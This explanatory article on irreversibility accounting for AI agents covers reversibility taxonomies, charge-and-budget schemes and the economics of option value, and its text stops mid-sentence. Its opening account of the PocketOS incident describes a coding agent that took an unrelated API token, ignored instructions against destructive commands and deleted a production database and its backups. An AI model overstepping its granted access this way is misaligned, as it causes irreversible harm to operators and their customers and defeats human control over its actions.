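# Irreversibility accounting in AI governance: pricing actions that cannot be undone and budgeting for them

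## What makes an action irreversible, and what does it mean to keep accounts of it?

Irreversibility accounting is a method of controlling AI systems according to how permanent the effects of their actions are. The operator gives each action a score for the consequences that nobody can undo, keeps a running total, and sets a limit at which the system must stop or ask for approval. Researchers have proposed the method mainly for AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to pursue a task over several steps. Most of the proposals date from 2026, and the evidence comes largely from simulations and recordings of past agent runs.

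The method presupposes that someone can tell which actions are irreversible. An incident from April 2026 shows why that is harder than it sounds.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent deleted its production database, the live record that the rental firms worked from, along with the backups. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched for an API token, a key that lets one program send commands to another company's service, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains,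 but it carried authority over everything PocketOS kept with its hosting company, Railway. The agent used it to send a single request that deleted the storage volume holding both the database and the backups in nine seconds.

Crane's most recent usable backup was three months old. More than thirty hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether anything newer survived. He spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, while their customers were already arriving to collect cars. Early press coverage followed his post. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the past few months of data, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* described lost reservations and sign-ups.

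The data was recovered. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said the company had recovered the database and the customer was "back up with all their data". Crane confirmed this. In Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), he is quoted as saying that Railway's chief executive restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out, and the chief executive gave the same figure. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) is slightly more cautious, describing the data as recovered "apparently in full". These accounts come from the two companies involved, but Crane had contacted lawyers a few days earlier and had no obvious reason to play down the loss.

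Railway could do this because it keeps offsite "disaster backups" for events such as hardware failure, even for customers who haven't set up their own. According to Abdelwahab, the agent's request had also deleted the backup entries, so the backups looked unavailable on the customer's screen.

Whether the deletion was irreversible depends on who was trying to undo it. On the Saturday, Crane had no way to restore the last three months of data, but Railway could do it in half an hour.

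Whether an action can be undone also depends on how it is done. If someone had deleted the same volume through Railway's web dashboard, the company would have kept the data for 48 hours. The API, which is meant for programs, had no such delay. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer deleted the wrong volume with the same API request and asked for help on Railway's forum (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread records no recovery. Yet two weeks later the company reversed the same kind of deletion for someone else.

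The opposite mistake soon followed. In May a customer wrote to the forum after a command inside the database had wiped its contents and left the storage volume intact. docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, had read about PocketOS and expected the same rescue. The reply was that Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a volume and did not extend to commands that customers ran in their own databases. To the business the two losses look alike, but the first had a way back through Railway and the second did not. (The customer had kept a copy of the raw database files and was trying to reconstruct the data from those.)

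How long recovery takes also matters. If a database is not restored until after the weekend, a clerk with a customer at the counter on Saturday morning has no record of the booking. Restoring the data later does not recover the lost hours.

Whether an action counts as reversible also depends on how much one is prepared to spend to undo it. In October 2026 an AI agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television series weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. (The broadcaster, TV4, attributes the loss to "the human factor" and not to AI.) The backup system had failed, but the raw footage survived, so the producers can recreate the season if they pay for months of editing again.

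Work on automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, makes this last point exact. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) defines reversal relative to a budget *k*. Its test uses a lower bound on the cost of reversal, meaning the true cost cannot be less than this figure. If the lower bound exceeds *k*, the action cannot be reversed within the budget, though a larger budget might suffice. If the lower bound is infinite, no finite budget is enough. Only this last case matches the everyday idea of something that cannot be undone at all, and it is much rarer than the word "irreversible" suggests.

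An action is irreversible if the available means cannot restore the earlier state within a stated time and at an acceptable cost. The label means little if any of these conditions is missing.

### Reversible, compensable, irreversible

Most of the 2026 literature sorts actions that change something in the world into three kinds. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) defines an action *a* as reversible if there is a second action, *a*⁻¹, such that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world exactly as it was. For example, creating a file is reversible because deleting the file undoes it. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that operate ordinary screen interfaces, gives the example of ticking a box on a form that nobody has submitted yet.

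An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but a further step can bring about a state that people can accept. For example, a traveller can cancel a ticket she has booked, but she loses the cancellation fee. That fee is the residual loss, which is whatever loss remains after all available recovery and compensation.

An action is irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensating for it would cost too much. Deleting the only copy of family photographs is an everyday example.

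*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint from a small Singapore laboratory, sets three conditions for exact reversal. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The actor must already have the authority to restore it without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. The PocketOS deletion meets the first condition because Railway had offsite copies. It fails the second because neither the agent nor Crane could reach those copies. It arguably fails the third too, since rental firms spent a day acting on a database with three months missing. By this standard, the deletion was never reversible for the agent, even though the data was eventually recovered.

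The lines between these kinds of action are less settled than the definitions make them look. Zhai and colleagues list a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count the deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the stored message, because deletion does not make the reader forget. Each view fits some emails, since a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but not a leaked salary list. The disagreement comes from classifying the tool ("send email") instead of the effects of each particular email, which are what can or cannot be undone. Formal grading schemes handle this problem with mixed success.

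An action's class can also change when the tools change. Zhai and colleagues argue that a better model cannot make it easier to undo what an agent has already done, so the tools should offer undo functions or postpone the irreversible step. Railway introduced a delay within days. According to Abdelwahab, every deletion through the API now waits 48 hours before it takes effect. If the request that destroyed PocketOS's database on 24 April were made today, the customer would have two days to reverse it, even with the same agent and token.

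### Permanent is not the same as serious

Whether an action can be undone is a separate question from how much harm it does. Suppose an office agent, rescheduling a meeting, tells a client that a colleague is on sick leave. The harm may be slight, but the agent can't make the client forget it. If a payroll agent pays ten thousand employees twice, millions leave the account in a minute, but the company gets nearly all of it back by adjusting next month's wages.

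Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat permanence and size of harm as separate questions. They note that a compensable action can still cause serious harm, or hurt people before the compensation arrives. A control that checks only for permanence will interrupt the agent over trivial emails and allow the double payroll. If it checks only the size of each action, it will miss small disclosures that add up to something large.

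An account needs a quantity that reflects both how much is at stake and how much of it can be recovered, and residual loss does. In the simplest case, it is the value at stake multiplied by the share that nobody can recover. A large loss with a high recovery rate can have the same residual loss as a small one with no recovery, which seems right if the aim is to measure how much worse off people end up. Residual loss omits some things, including what economists call quasi-option value, the value of what one could still learn and use by not acting yet.

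### A charge, a running total and a limit

The charge is the amount entered for one action. Some papers call it a toll. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) measures it against a safe default, which is the less consequential action the agent would take if refused, such as saving a draft. The running total is the sum of charges over a period, for one agent or for many. The limit is the total at which the agent must stop or seek approval.

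The barest version comes from a proposal for military agents, *The Controllability Trap* (2026). Every available action *a* gets a score ι(*a*) between 0 and 1 for how far its consequences resist undoing. The agent keeps the sum

$$I_C(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \iota(a_j)$$

over its first *t* actions, and when the sum reaches a limit set by the commander it must pause until a human re-authorises it. Because the score measures permanence alone, it has the weakness just described: a trivial but permanent act uses up as much of the limit as a grave one.

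Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, charge residual loss instead, and their running example shows why a total is useful. Fifty purchasing agents work for one company. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company is willing to have $250,000 exposed over a trading day. A supplier's price jumps, and it becomes sensible for all fifty agents to buy immediately.

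The usual safeguard here is an approval gate, which stops each action until a person or a rule allows it but keeps no running total. The gate passes one order after another because each is below $50,000, and the company ends up far over its limit even though every check was correct.

With an account, each order carries a charge, which Mohammadi and Bindschaedler set at 52% of the order's value. This figure is cautious, since the unrecovered loss would exceed it only one time in twenty. A typical order in their example is about $15,000, so its charge is $7,800. If every order were that size, the first 32 would bring the total to $249,600. The 33rd would take it past the $250,000 limit, so the system would refuse it even though it looks exactly like the earlier orders.

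The two researchers simulated this company 300 times. With gates alone, the fifty agents broke the limit in every run, and their exposure averaged 2.4 times the limit. With the account, they never broke it. At a thousand agents, the gates let through 48 times the permitted exposure. That last figure calls for caution, because the researchers kept the limit at $250,000 while multiplying the number of agents by twenty, and a real company would probably have revised one or the other. Regardless of the simulation, a check that assesses one action at a time cannot enforce a limit on a sum. But the simulation cannot show that anyone could set the charges correctly for a real company, and Mohammadi and Bindschaedler call pricing the central open problem.

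The PocketOS case is weaker evidence for accounts than it first appears. One request did all the damage, so requiring approval to delete volumes would have been enough, provided that Railway enforced the requirement. The agent ignored written instructions against destructive commands, and an account that relied on its cooperation would have worked no better. The case also shows how hard it is to set the charge. Anyone at PocketOS pricing the deletion in advance would have counted three months of customer records as lost, because nobody there knew about the offsite copies. The actual loss was a weekend of disruption and a lot of manual work.

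### From a tool call to a society

All of this concerns the smallest scale, the tool call, which is one request by an agent to an outside program, such as a payment, an email or a deletion. Tool calls are discrete and leave enormous numbers of records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions between people and agents to study, among other things, whether the agents' actions were risky. Irreversibility accounting should therefore be more likely to work for tool calls than at larger scales.

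Releasing a model is a larger decision. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded. A developer that runs the model only on its own servers can switch it off, but cannot undo what people have already done with it. Someone identifiable still makes the decision, but there are few past cases for estimating a charge, and outsiders would bear much of the loss.

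A society's reliance on AI is harder still, because it can become irreversible through purchases and software updates that are each reversible, so there may be no single decision to charge for. A hospital that uses software to read its scans can go back to radiologists after a year with little trouble. After twenty years, the radiologists may have retired with nobody trained to replace them, and going back would mean rebuilding the profession.

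## Why can an irreversible action cost more than the damage it is expected to do?

Residual loss covers what people do not recover when an action turns out badly. It leaves out a further loss that economists identified in 1974, which is that an irreversible action also removes the chance to use what people would have learned by waiting. Acting now can therefore be a mistake even if the expected benefits exceed the expected damage.

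Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, wrote about developing wilderness. If a company clears a forest and biologists later discover that one of its plants had medical uses, the discovery comes too late to help anyone. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, made a similar argument about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Both papers criticized a shortcut in cost-benefit analysis, in which the analyst replaces each uncertain future amount with its average and then treats the average as certain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, counts himself among the generations of analysts who had done this.

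### Deciding before and after the facts are in

Suppose a company has moved its records to a new computer system. It can delete the old database now, or keep it for another year and decide then. The amounts below are the company's gains or losses compared with keeping the old database for good, in thousands of dollars at today's value.

Deleting the old database now saves the company 10 in running costs this year. There is a 70% chance that the new system holds everything the company needs, in which case the deletion saves another 60 in later years. There is a 30% chance that some essential records were never transferred, and not having the old database would then cost the company 100. The company will know by the end of the year whether any are missing, even if it keeps the old database, because its accountants will have used every part of the new system by then.

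On average, deleting now is worth 10 + (0.7 × 60) − (0.3 × 100) = 22, after subtracting the expected damage of 30.

Now suppose the company waits a year but learns nothing. It gives up the saving of 10 and faces the same gamble a year later, which is worth 42 − 30 = 12. That is better than nothing, so it would delete the database then. Deleting now therefore looks better than waiting by 10.

If the company does learn, it deletes the old database only if the new system is complete, which saves 60. If records are missing, it keeps the old database and loses nothing. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 60 = 42, which is 20 more than deleting now, because the company gives up 10 but avoids a 30% chance of losing 100.

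The benefit of waiting depends on the accountants finding something out. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, states that delay gains nothing if no information can resolve the uncertainty. The company would then compare 22 with 12 again, and should delete the database today.

The general version needs a few symbols. Let θ be the uncertain fact, here whether the new system is complete. B₁(1) is the benefit in the first period if one acts, and B₁(0) is the benefit if one waits. B₂(1, θ) is the benefit in the second period if one has acted by then, and B₂(0, θ) is the benefit if one has not. E means the average over the possible values of θ, and max means the larger of two amounts. The value of waiting without learning is

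$$V_{\text{blind}} = B_1(0) + \max\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\; E[B_2(1,\theta)]\}$$

and the value of waiting with learning is

$$V_{\text{learn}} = B_1(0) + E[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\; B_2(1,\theta)\}].$$

The only difference is the order of the last two steps. Someone who learns nothing averages over the possibilities and then picks the better option. Someone who learns θ picks the better option in each case, and the average comes afterwards. Quasi-option value is the gap between the two:

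$$QOV = V_{\text{learn}} - V_{\text{blind}} = 42 - 12 = 30.$$

This gap can't be negative, because a person who has learned something can always ignore it and do what she would have done anyway. The value of acting now is

$$V_{\text{act}} = B_1(1) + E[B_2(1,\theta)] = 22$$

whether or not anyone learns θ. Once the database is gone, the accountants' discovery is of no use.

*Information and the Concept of Option Value* (Hanemann, 1989) relates quasi-option value to the value of information, a standard idea in decision theory. Quasi-option value is the value of information on the condition that one has not yet acted. This condition affects the amount. Before making any decision, the company should pay at most 20 for the accountants' findings, because without them it would delete now (worth 22) and with them it would wait (worth 42). But if it has already decided to wait, the findings raise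 the value of its position from 12 to 42, a gain of 30. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) shows that the conditional value is always at least as large as the unconditional one.

### Turning the lost learning into a charge

Fisher and Hanemann's earlier paper, *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), is closer to accounting. It describes quasi-option value as a "shadow tax on development", an amount that could be added to the cost of acting to correct a decision-maker who ignores the prospect of learning more later.

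A manager who makes this mistake compares 22 for deleting now with 12 for waiting, and deletes. If the company charges her 30 for the deletion, its value to her falls to −8, so she waits. Waiting is now better by 20, the same margin as if she had taken learning into account.

Any charge above 10 would have changed her mind in this case, but a charge of 30 also gives the right answer when the immediate saving is different. If deleting the database saved 35 this year instead of 10, it would be worth 47, or 17 after the charge. That is still more than 12, so she would delete it. She would be right to, because 47 is also more than the 42 that waiting and learning is worth. Arrow and Fisher treat irreversibility as lowering the benefits of an action, which one then weighs against the costs as usual, so an irreversible action can still be right.

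The charge does not count the expected damage twice, although it happens to equal it (0.3 × 100 = 30). The manager's figure of 22 for deleting now is correct and includes the damage. Her figure of 12 for waiting is wrong because it includes damage that the company would avoid by waiting and learning. Adding 30 to the value of waiting would correct the comparison, and the charge has the same effect by taking 30 off the value of deleting now.

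After subtracting the charge, the manager should compare what remains with the value of waiting without learning, which is 12. Suppose the immediate saving is 20, which makes deletion worth 32. Subtracting the charge of 30 leaves 2. If she approves anything above zero, she will delete the database, although waiting is worth 42. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, calls the 12 the "simple option value". He shows that exceeding the quasi-option value, here 30, is necessary for acting now but not enough, because the benefit has to exceed the sum of the two values, 42. A control system that approved every action whose benefit exceeded its quasi-option value would therefore act too early in some cases.

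The charge first rises and then falls as the action becomes more dangerous. It rises as the chance of missing records goes up from 30%, and peaks at 37.5 when that chance is 37.5%, where the gamble is worth zero on average. At a 60% chance, a company that learned nothing would keep the database anyway, so learning can help only by showing that deletion is safe, which is worth 0.4 × 60 = 24. When the outcome is certain, the charge is zero because there is nothing to learn. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) finds the same in a more general model, where the prospect of information favours caution only if the news could be either good or bad. A lower charge doesn't let dangerous actions through, because the expected damage is deducted separately. At a 60% chance, deleting now is worth −26 even before the charge is deducted.

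Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 paper, a reply to the economist A. Myrick Freeman, concedes his point that quasi-option value cannot be estimated separately, because it is a result of a proper decision analysis and not an input to one. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use it as a price. In the example, calculating the 30 requires knowing that waiting is worth 42 with learning and 12 without. Someone who knows the 42 can compare it directly with 22 and does not need a charge. The charge is useful mainly when one person does the analysis and another makes the decisions. An operator who sets charges for an AI agent is in roughly that position, though most such schemes also price other things.

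Few people have tried to estimate quasi-option value in a real case. Fisher and Hanemann tried to do so in their 1989 paper, using a wild relative of corn found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Unlike farmed corn, it grows back every year, so breeders might be able to use it to make corn cheaper to grow. Clearing the land would have destroyed the plant.

Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving the habitat would bring any benefit, with a best case of $6.8 billion. The expected future benefits were $3.1 billion for developing the land and about $760 million for preserving it. Even so, quasi-option value was $328 million. Development was worth starting only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. An analyst who ignored learning would have started for any positive difference. Fisher and Hanemann call the example partly hypothetical,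 and the probabilities were assumptions, so the figure mainly shows that the correction need not be trivial.

### What the right to wait is worth

Investment theory reached a similar idea through different reasoning. Pindyck (1990) notes in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that for most business investments, the firm can't get its money back but can usually delay. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck built on this by comparing the chance to invest with a call option, a financial contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that could build a factory holds a similar right, and it uses up that right by building.

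Fisher sets out a simple version of their model, in which a firm can pay a fixed sum for a factory that will make one widget in every period forever. The price of widgets will either rise or fall after the first period and then stay constant. If the firm builds immediately, it has the factory even if the price falls, whereas waiting one period lets it build only if the price rises.

Dixit and Pindyck define the value of the option to wait as what the opportunity is worth if the firm may act now or later, minus what it would be worth if the firm had to act now or never. For the company with the old database, the opportunity is worth 42 if the company can wait and 22 if it must decide now, since deleting now is better than never deleting. The option to wait is therefore worth 20.

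So the same decision has a quasi-option value of 30 and a Dixit-Pindyck option value of 20. Fisher argued in 1997 that the two concepts were equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, showed that they were not, and split the Dixit-Pindyck value into two parts:

$$\underbrace{V_{\text{learn}} - V_{\text{act}}}_{20} = \underbrace{V_{\text{learn}} - V_{\text{blind}}}_{30} + \underbrace{V_{\text{blind}} - V_{\text{act}}}_{-10}$$

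The 30 is quasi-option value. The −10 is what Mensink and Requate call the pure postponement value, the gain or loss from delay if nobody learns anything. Here it is the year of running costs that the company could have saved. The equation holds when acting now is worth more than never acting but less than waiting to learn. Traeger gives a longer formula for the other cases.

Fisher's mistake was to cancel the first-period benefits when he compared the formulas for the two concepts. Cancelling them is correct only if a decision-maker who ignores learning would also have waited. If the manager in the example ignored learning, she would have deleted the database at once, so her saving of 10 doesn't cancel. *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* (Aslaksen and Synnestvedt, 2004) partly defends Fisher. It finds that the two values are equal when a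 decision-maker who ignores learning would have waited, provided both calculations assume the same fallback for not acting in the first period.

Anyone setting a charge has to pick the right one of these figures. The 20 is the Dixit-Pindyck value, or how much worse off the company would be if it deleted the database today instead of waiting. A charge set this way may not stop a manager who ignores learning. Suppose the immediate saving is 25, so that deleting now is worth 37. Waiting is still better, at 42, and the Dixit-Pindyck value is the difference, 5. But the manager values waiting at only 12. A charge of 5 would leave deletion at 32, so she would go ahead. The charge is too small because the saving that makes deletion more attractive also lowers the charge. A charge of 30 would leave deletion at 7, and she would correctly wait.

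### An older "option value"

Arrow and Fisher put "quasi" in front of "option value" because Burton Weisbrod had already introduced the shorter term in 1964 for goods that people may or may not want in the future. Someone who isn't sure she will ever visit a national park may still be willing to pay something to keep it open. Weisbrod's option value is the difference between what she would pay in advance for guaranteed access and the average benefit she expects from it.

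Graham-Tomasi explains that this difference comes from risk aversion. It is a premium for certainty and can exist even if nobody learns anything. Bishop (1982), in *Option value*, argued that it may be positive, negative or zero for a risk-averse person.

The premium can be negative. Suppose a shopkeeper would visit the park only in years when business is good. If she buys guaranteed access in advance, she pays for it even in bad years, when money is tight, but benefits only when she is already comfortable. The purchase widens the gap between her good and bad years, and because she dislikes risk, she will pay less than the average benefit. Her neighbour, who goes to the park only in lean years when he can't afford a holiday abroad, may pay more than the average benefit, because the park helps him when he most needs it.

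Quasi-option value doesn't depend on attitudes to risk. The figure of 30 for the database uses plain averages, so it applies to a company that doesn't mind risk at all. In an all-or-nothing decision like deletion it is also never negative. (If the decision is how much to do, such as how many trees to cut, Graham-Tomasi notes that the correcting tax can have either sign unless one adds further assumptions.)

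The distinction also applies to charges for AI agents. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's 52% charge on purchase orders guards against unusually large losses, but it doesn't include the value of what the company might learn by holding an order back.

### Reversibility at a price

So far the deletion has been completely irreversible. Suppose instead that if records turn out to be missing, the company can hire a specialist to rebuild the old database from printouts at a cost of *k*, and that this leaves it exactly where it would have been if it had never deleted anything. (*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* uses the same letter for the most one is prepared to spend on a reversal. Here it is what the reversal actually costs.)

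As long as *k* is below 100, rebuilding is cheaper than living with the loss. Deleting now is then worth

$$10 + 0.7 \times 60 - 0.3k = 52 - 0.3k.$$

Waiting is still worth 42. Deleting now is better if 0.3*k* is less than 10, which means that *k* must be below about 33.3.

The correct charge also changes. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt, following Hanemann, write quasi-option value as the value of information to someone who has waited, minus its value to someone who has acted. If nobody can undo the action, information is worth nothing after acting, so the subtraction makes no difference. But a company that can rebuild its database can use the accountants' findings even after the deletion, because they show whether it needs to rebuild. The findings raise the value of having deleted from 22 to 52 − 0.3*k*, a gain of 30 − 0.3*k*. Subtracting this gain from 30 leaves a charge of 0.3*k*, the chance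 of needing to undo the deletion multiplied by the cost of undoing it.

| Cost of rebuilding (*k*) | Value of deleting now | Value of waiting | Correct charge | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 42 | 0 | Delete now |
| 20 | 46 | 42 | 6 | Delete now |
| 33.3 | 42 | 42 | 10 | Equal |
| 50 | 37 | 42 | 15 | Wait |
| 100 or more | 22 | 42 | 30 | Wait |

If undoing the deletion is free, deleting now is better by 10 no matter how likely it is that records are missing. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”*, a paper on the theory of capital, similarly finds that uncertainty has no effect on when to invest if the investor can fully reverse the investment. At the other end of the table, the option to rebuild makes no difference if it costs more than 100, because the company would accept the loss instead.

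Actions between the fully reversible and the fully irreversible differ in how much they cost to undo. Graham-Tomasi reports a similar definition of flexibility by the economists Jones and Ostroy, in which one position is more flexible than another if a person can reach more alternatives from it at any given cost.

The price also depends on who has to undo the action. In the PocketOS case, *k* was far higher for Crane than for Railway.

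A company can also lower *k* before it acts. Suppose the company in the example first copies its old database to cheap storage and can restore the copy for free if needed. Deleting now is then worth 52 minus the price of the copy, and waiting is still worth 42. If the copy costs less than 10, the company should make it and delete the database today.

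## When is it better to act now than to keep the option open?

In the database example, the company should keep the old records for a year because it expects to learn whether any are missing. Economists call the general claim the irreversibility effect: the more someone expects to learn before her next decision, the less she should commit irreversibly today. The claim holds for all-or-nothing decisions like the deletion, but it can fail when the decision is how much to do.

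In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) compares two situations that have the same risks and choices but differ in how much the decision-maker will learn before her second decision. If her first decision is all or nothing, more information can only raise the value of waiting, so anyone who would wait for a little information would also wait for more.

### Deciding how much to commit

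One of Epstein's examples is a planner who can pave any part of a stretch of farmland now, and more of it later, but can never turn a highway back into a farm. The more she expects to learn, the less she should pave today. Let *x* be the amount of farmland she keeps and *bᵢ* the probability she will give to each possible future *i* after hearing the news. Let *gᵢ* be what one more acre would be worth as farmland in that future, minus its worth as highway. The later value of keeping one more acre today is

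$$\max\Big\{0,\; \sum_i b_i\, g_i(x)\Big\}.$$

The zero is there because she can still pave the acre if the news favours highways. Suppose *g* is equally likely to be +10 or −10. If she learns nothing, *g* averages zero, so keeping the acre open is worth nothing. If she learns which it is, keeping it open is worth 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 5.

The prospect of learning more can also be a reason to do more of something irreversible now, such as using up a limited supply. Suppose a hiker camps at a fork in the trail with four litres of water, and needs a litre for each hour of walking. There is a well an hour along each path, but one of them is dry. If nobody can tell her which, she must keep three litres, enough to try one path, come back and take the other. That leaves one litre to drink tonight. If she knows that a ranger will come by in the morning and tell her, she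 needs to keep only one litre and can drink three tonight.

Epstein finds the same conflict in a model of saving, where a person will learn something about the return on her savings before deciding how much more to save. Better information lets her use her savings more effectively, which is a reason to save more. It also gives her less to worry about, which is a reason to spend more now. The outcome depends on her relative risk aversion, a measure of how much she dislikes gambling with a given percentage of her spending. The prospect of information makes her save more if this measure is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same amount if it is exactly 1.

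A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, argues that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognized, but confirms that it fails when people are unwilling to shift consumption between periods. In Epstein's savings model, these are the people with high risk aversion.

### Actions that build up damage

Economists often applied the irreversibility effect to climate change, arguing that the prospect of better science was a reason to cut emissions sooner. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's sufficient conditions for the effect. When they added learning to an empirical model, the optimal cuts today were smaller for most parameter values.

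Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, explains that irreversibility should change today's decision only when it might prevent people from doing what they will later want to do. In the simplest case, the only limit is that emissions can't go below zero. If nobody is ever likely to want negative emissions, that limit doesn't matter, and people can postpone expensive cuts until they know how large the cuts need to be. But Pindyck adds that if the cost of cutting emissions rises more than proportionally with the size of the cut, a small cut now can avoid a much more expensive one later.

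In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) show that whether to act now or wait depends on which of two opposing effects is stronger. In their model, people consume a product that may be toxic over two periods, and the damage depends on their total consumption. Better science will let them adjust their consumption in the second period. That makes them better off on average, so they worry less and consume more today. But their future consumption will also vary more with what scientists learn, and prudent people prepare for that by consuming less today.

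If *v* is the benefit that people get from consumption, risk aversion is *A* = −*v*″/*v*′ and prudence, the strength of the motive to save against future risks, is *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″. Better information reduces consumption today only if

$$P \ge 2A.$$

This condition is strict. For people whose relative risk aversion is a constant γ, prudence at consumption *c* is (γ + 1)/*c* and absolute risk aversion is γ/*c*. Prudence is therefore at least twice risk aversion only when γ + 1 ≥ 2γ, or γ ≤ 1. Gollier and colleagues report that estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100.

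They ran a numerical example in which the news can shift the odds of high damage from 50:50 to as much as 70:30. With γ at 0.5, the prospect of this news cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4. When they added a rule that nobody could remove the substance faster than it decayed naturally, consumption fell below 2. With γ at 2, better information raised consumption without the rule, but with the rule, consumption fell at some levels of information and rose at others.

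Most of an AI agent's tool calls are all-or-nothing choices, so the irreversibility effect applies to each of them, and the prospect of learning more is a reason to wait. But the size of an irreversibility budget is a choice about how much to allow, so expecting to learn a lot over the next month isn't necessarily a reason for an operator to set a smaller budget today.

### What inaction can lose for good

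So far waiting has cost the company only a year of savings. But precautions can be irreversible too. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) studies the tension between emitting too much, which may leave a society stuck with the pollution, and buying too much pollution-control equipment, which may leave it stuck with equipment it didn't need. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) summarizes the result. Faster learning favours lower emissions if the precautions can be reversed at no loss, but if some of their cost is unrecoverable, it can favour either lower or higher emissions.

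*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives a numerical example. A government can end emissions of 300,000 tons a year by spending an unrecoverable $2 billion. Each ton of the pollutant does $20 of damage each year it remains, and the stock decays by 2% a year. After ten years, the damage will turn out to be either $10 or $30 a ton, with equal probability. At a discount rate of 4%, the expected benefits are worth $2.5 billion today, so under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government should act now.

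Suppose the government waits ten years and acts only if the damage is high. It has a 50% chance of never paying, and otherwise pays ten years later. At today's value, this saves

$$2 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-0.04 \times 10}\right) = 1.330 \text{ billion dollars}.$$

Waiting also causes $1.243 billion of extra damage. Of this, $824 million comes from ten more years of emissions, and $419 million from emissions that continue afterwards if the damage proves low. Waiting is therefore better by $87 million. But if the pollutant decays by only 1% a year, the extra damage rises to $1.492 billion, and acting now is better by $162 million.

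Greater uncertainty about environmental damage can strengthen the case for waiting. In Pindyck's example, changing the possible damage from $10 or $30 a ton to $0 or $40 leaves the average unchanged but, at the original rate of decay, increases the advantage of waiting to $506 million. Pindyck explains that the value of waiting here comes from the low-damage outcome, where the government would regret having spent the money.

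An account that charges only for actions is biased towards inaction. Suppose an agent that monitors a company's servers notices somebody copying customer records, and there is a 50% chance that it is theft. The agent can shut the server down immediately, which destroys $5,000 of unsaved work, or wait an hour for a manager to investigate. If it is theft, the delay will expose records at a cost of $40,000, and the manager will have to shut the server down anyway. Waiting therefore costs 0.5 × $45,000 = $22,500 on average. If the account charges $5,000 for the shutdown and nothing for the delay, an agent near the end of its budget will wait.

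*Insuring Every Action* measures the charge against a safe default, which solves this problem only if the operator also counts what would be lost by taking the default. In this case, waiting for approval is more dangerous than acting.

### When only acting reveals the answer

Acting now can be better than waiting when people can learn an action's effects only by taking it. Pindyck's 2006 paper mentions a climate model by the economists Kelly and Kolstad in which the ability to learn can justify higher emissions now, because a higher concentration of greenhouse gases reveals more about the damage they do.

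The company with the old database could be in a similar position. Suppose its staff go back to the old system whenever they can't find something in the new one, and never report what was missing. The company would then learn nothing by waiting a year, so it would be better to delete the database now, which is worth 22.

The company could also switch the old database off for a year without deleting it. Staff will soon complain if anything is missing, and the company can then switch the database back on. If the disruption costs 5, the trial is worth 42 − 5 = 37, which is more than either deleting or waiting. It is worth running as long as the disruption costs less than 20.

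Gaurav Tewari of Omega Venture Partners, a venture investor, uses a theoretical model in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) to compare the same three choices for firms adopting AI. In each period, a firm's surplus is its skill at using AI multiplied by the quality of the AI available. In the baseline, the firm's skill is 0.8 and the quality of AI is 1. Full deployment costs 2, which the firm can't recover. AI will improve by an unknown amount in the next period.

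If the firm deploys now, it earns 0.8 immediately and its skill rises to 1.0. However, it has built its system around today's AI, so it captures only a share ρ of the improvement. If the expected quality of AI in the next period is 1.8 and the firm discounts that period's surplus by 5%, deploying is worth

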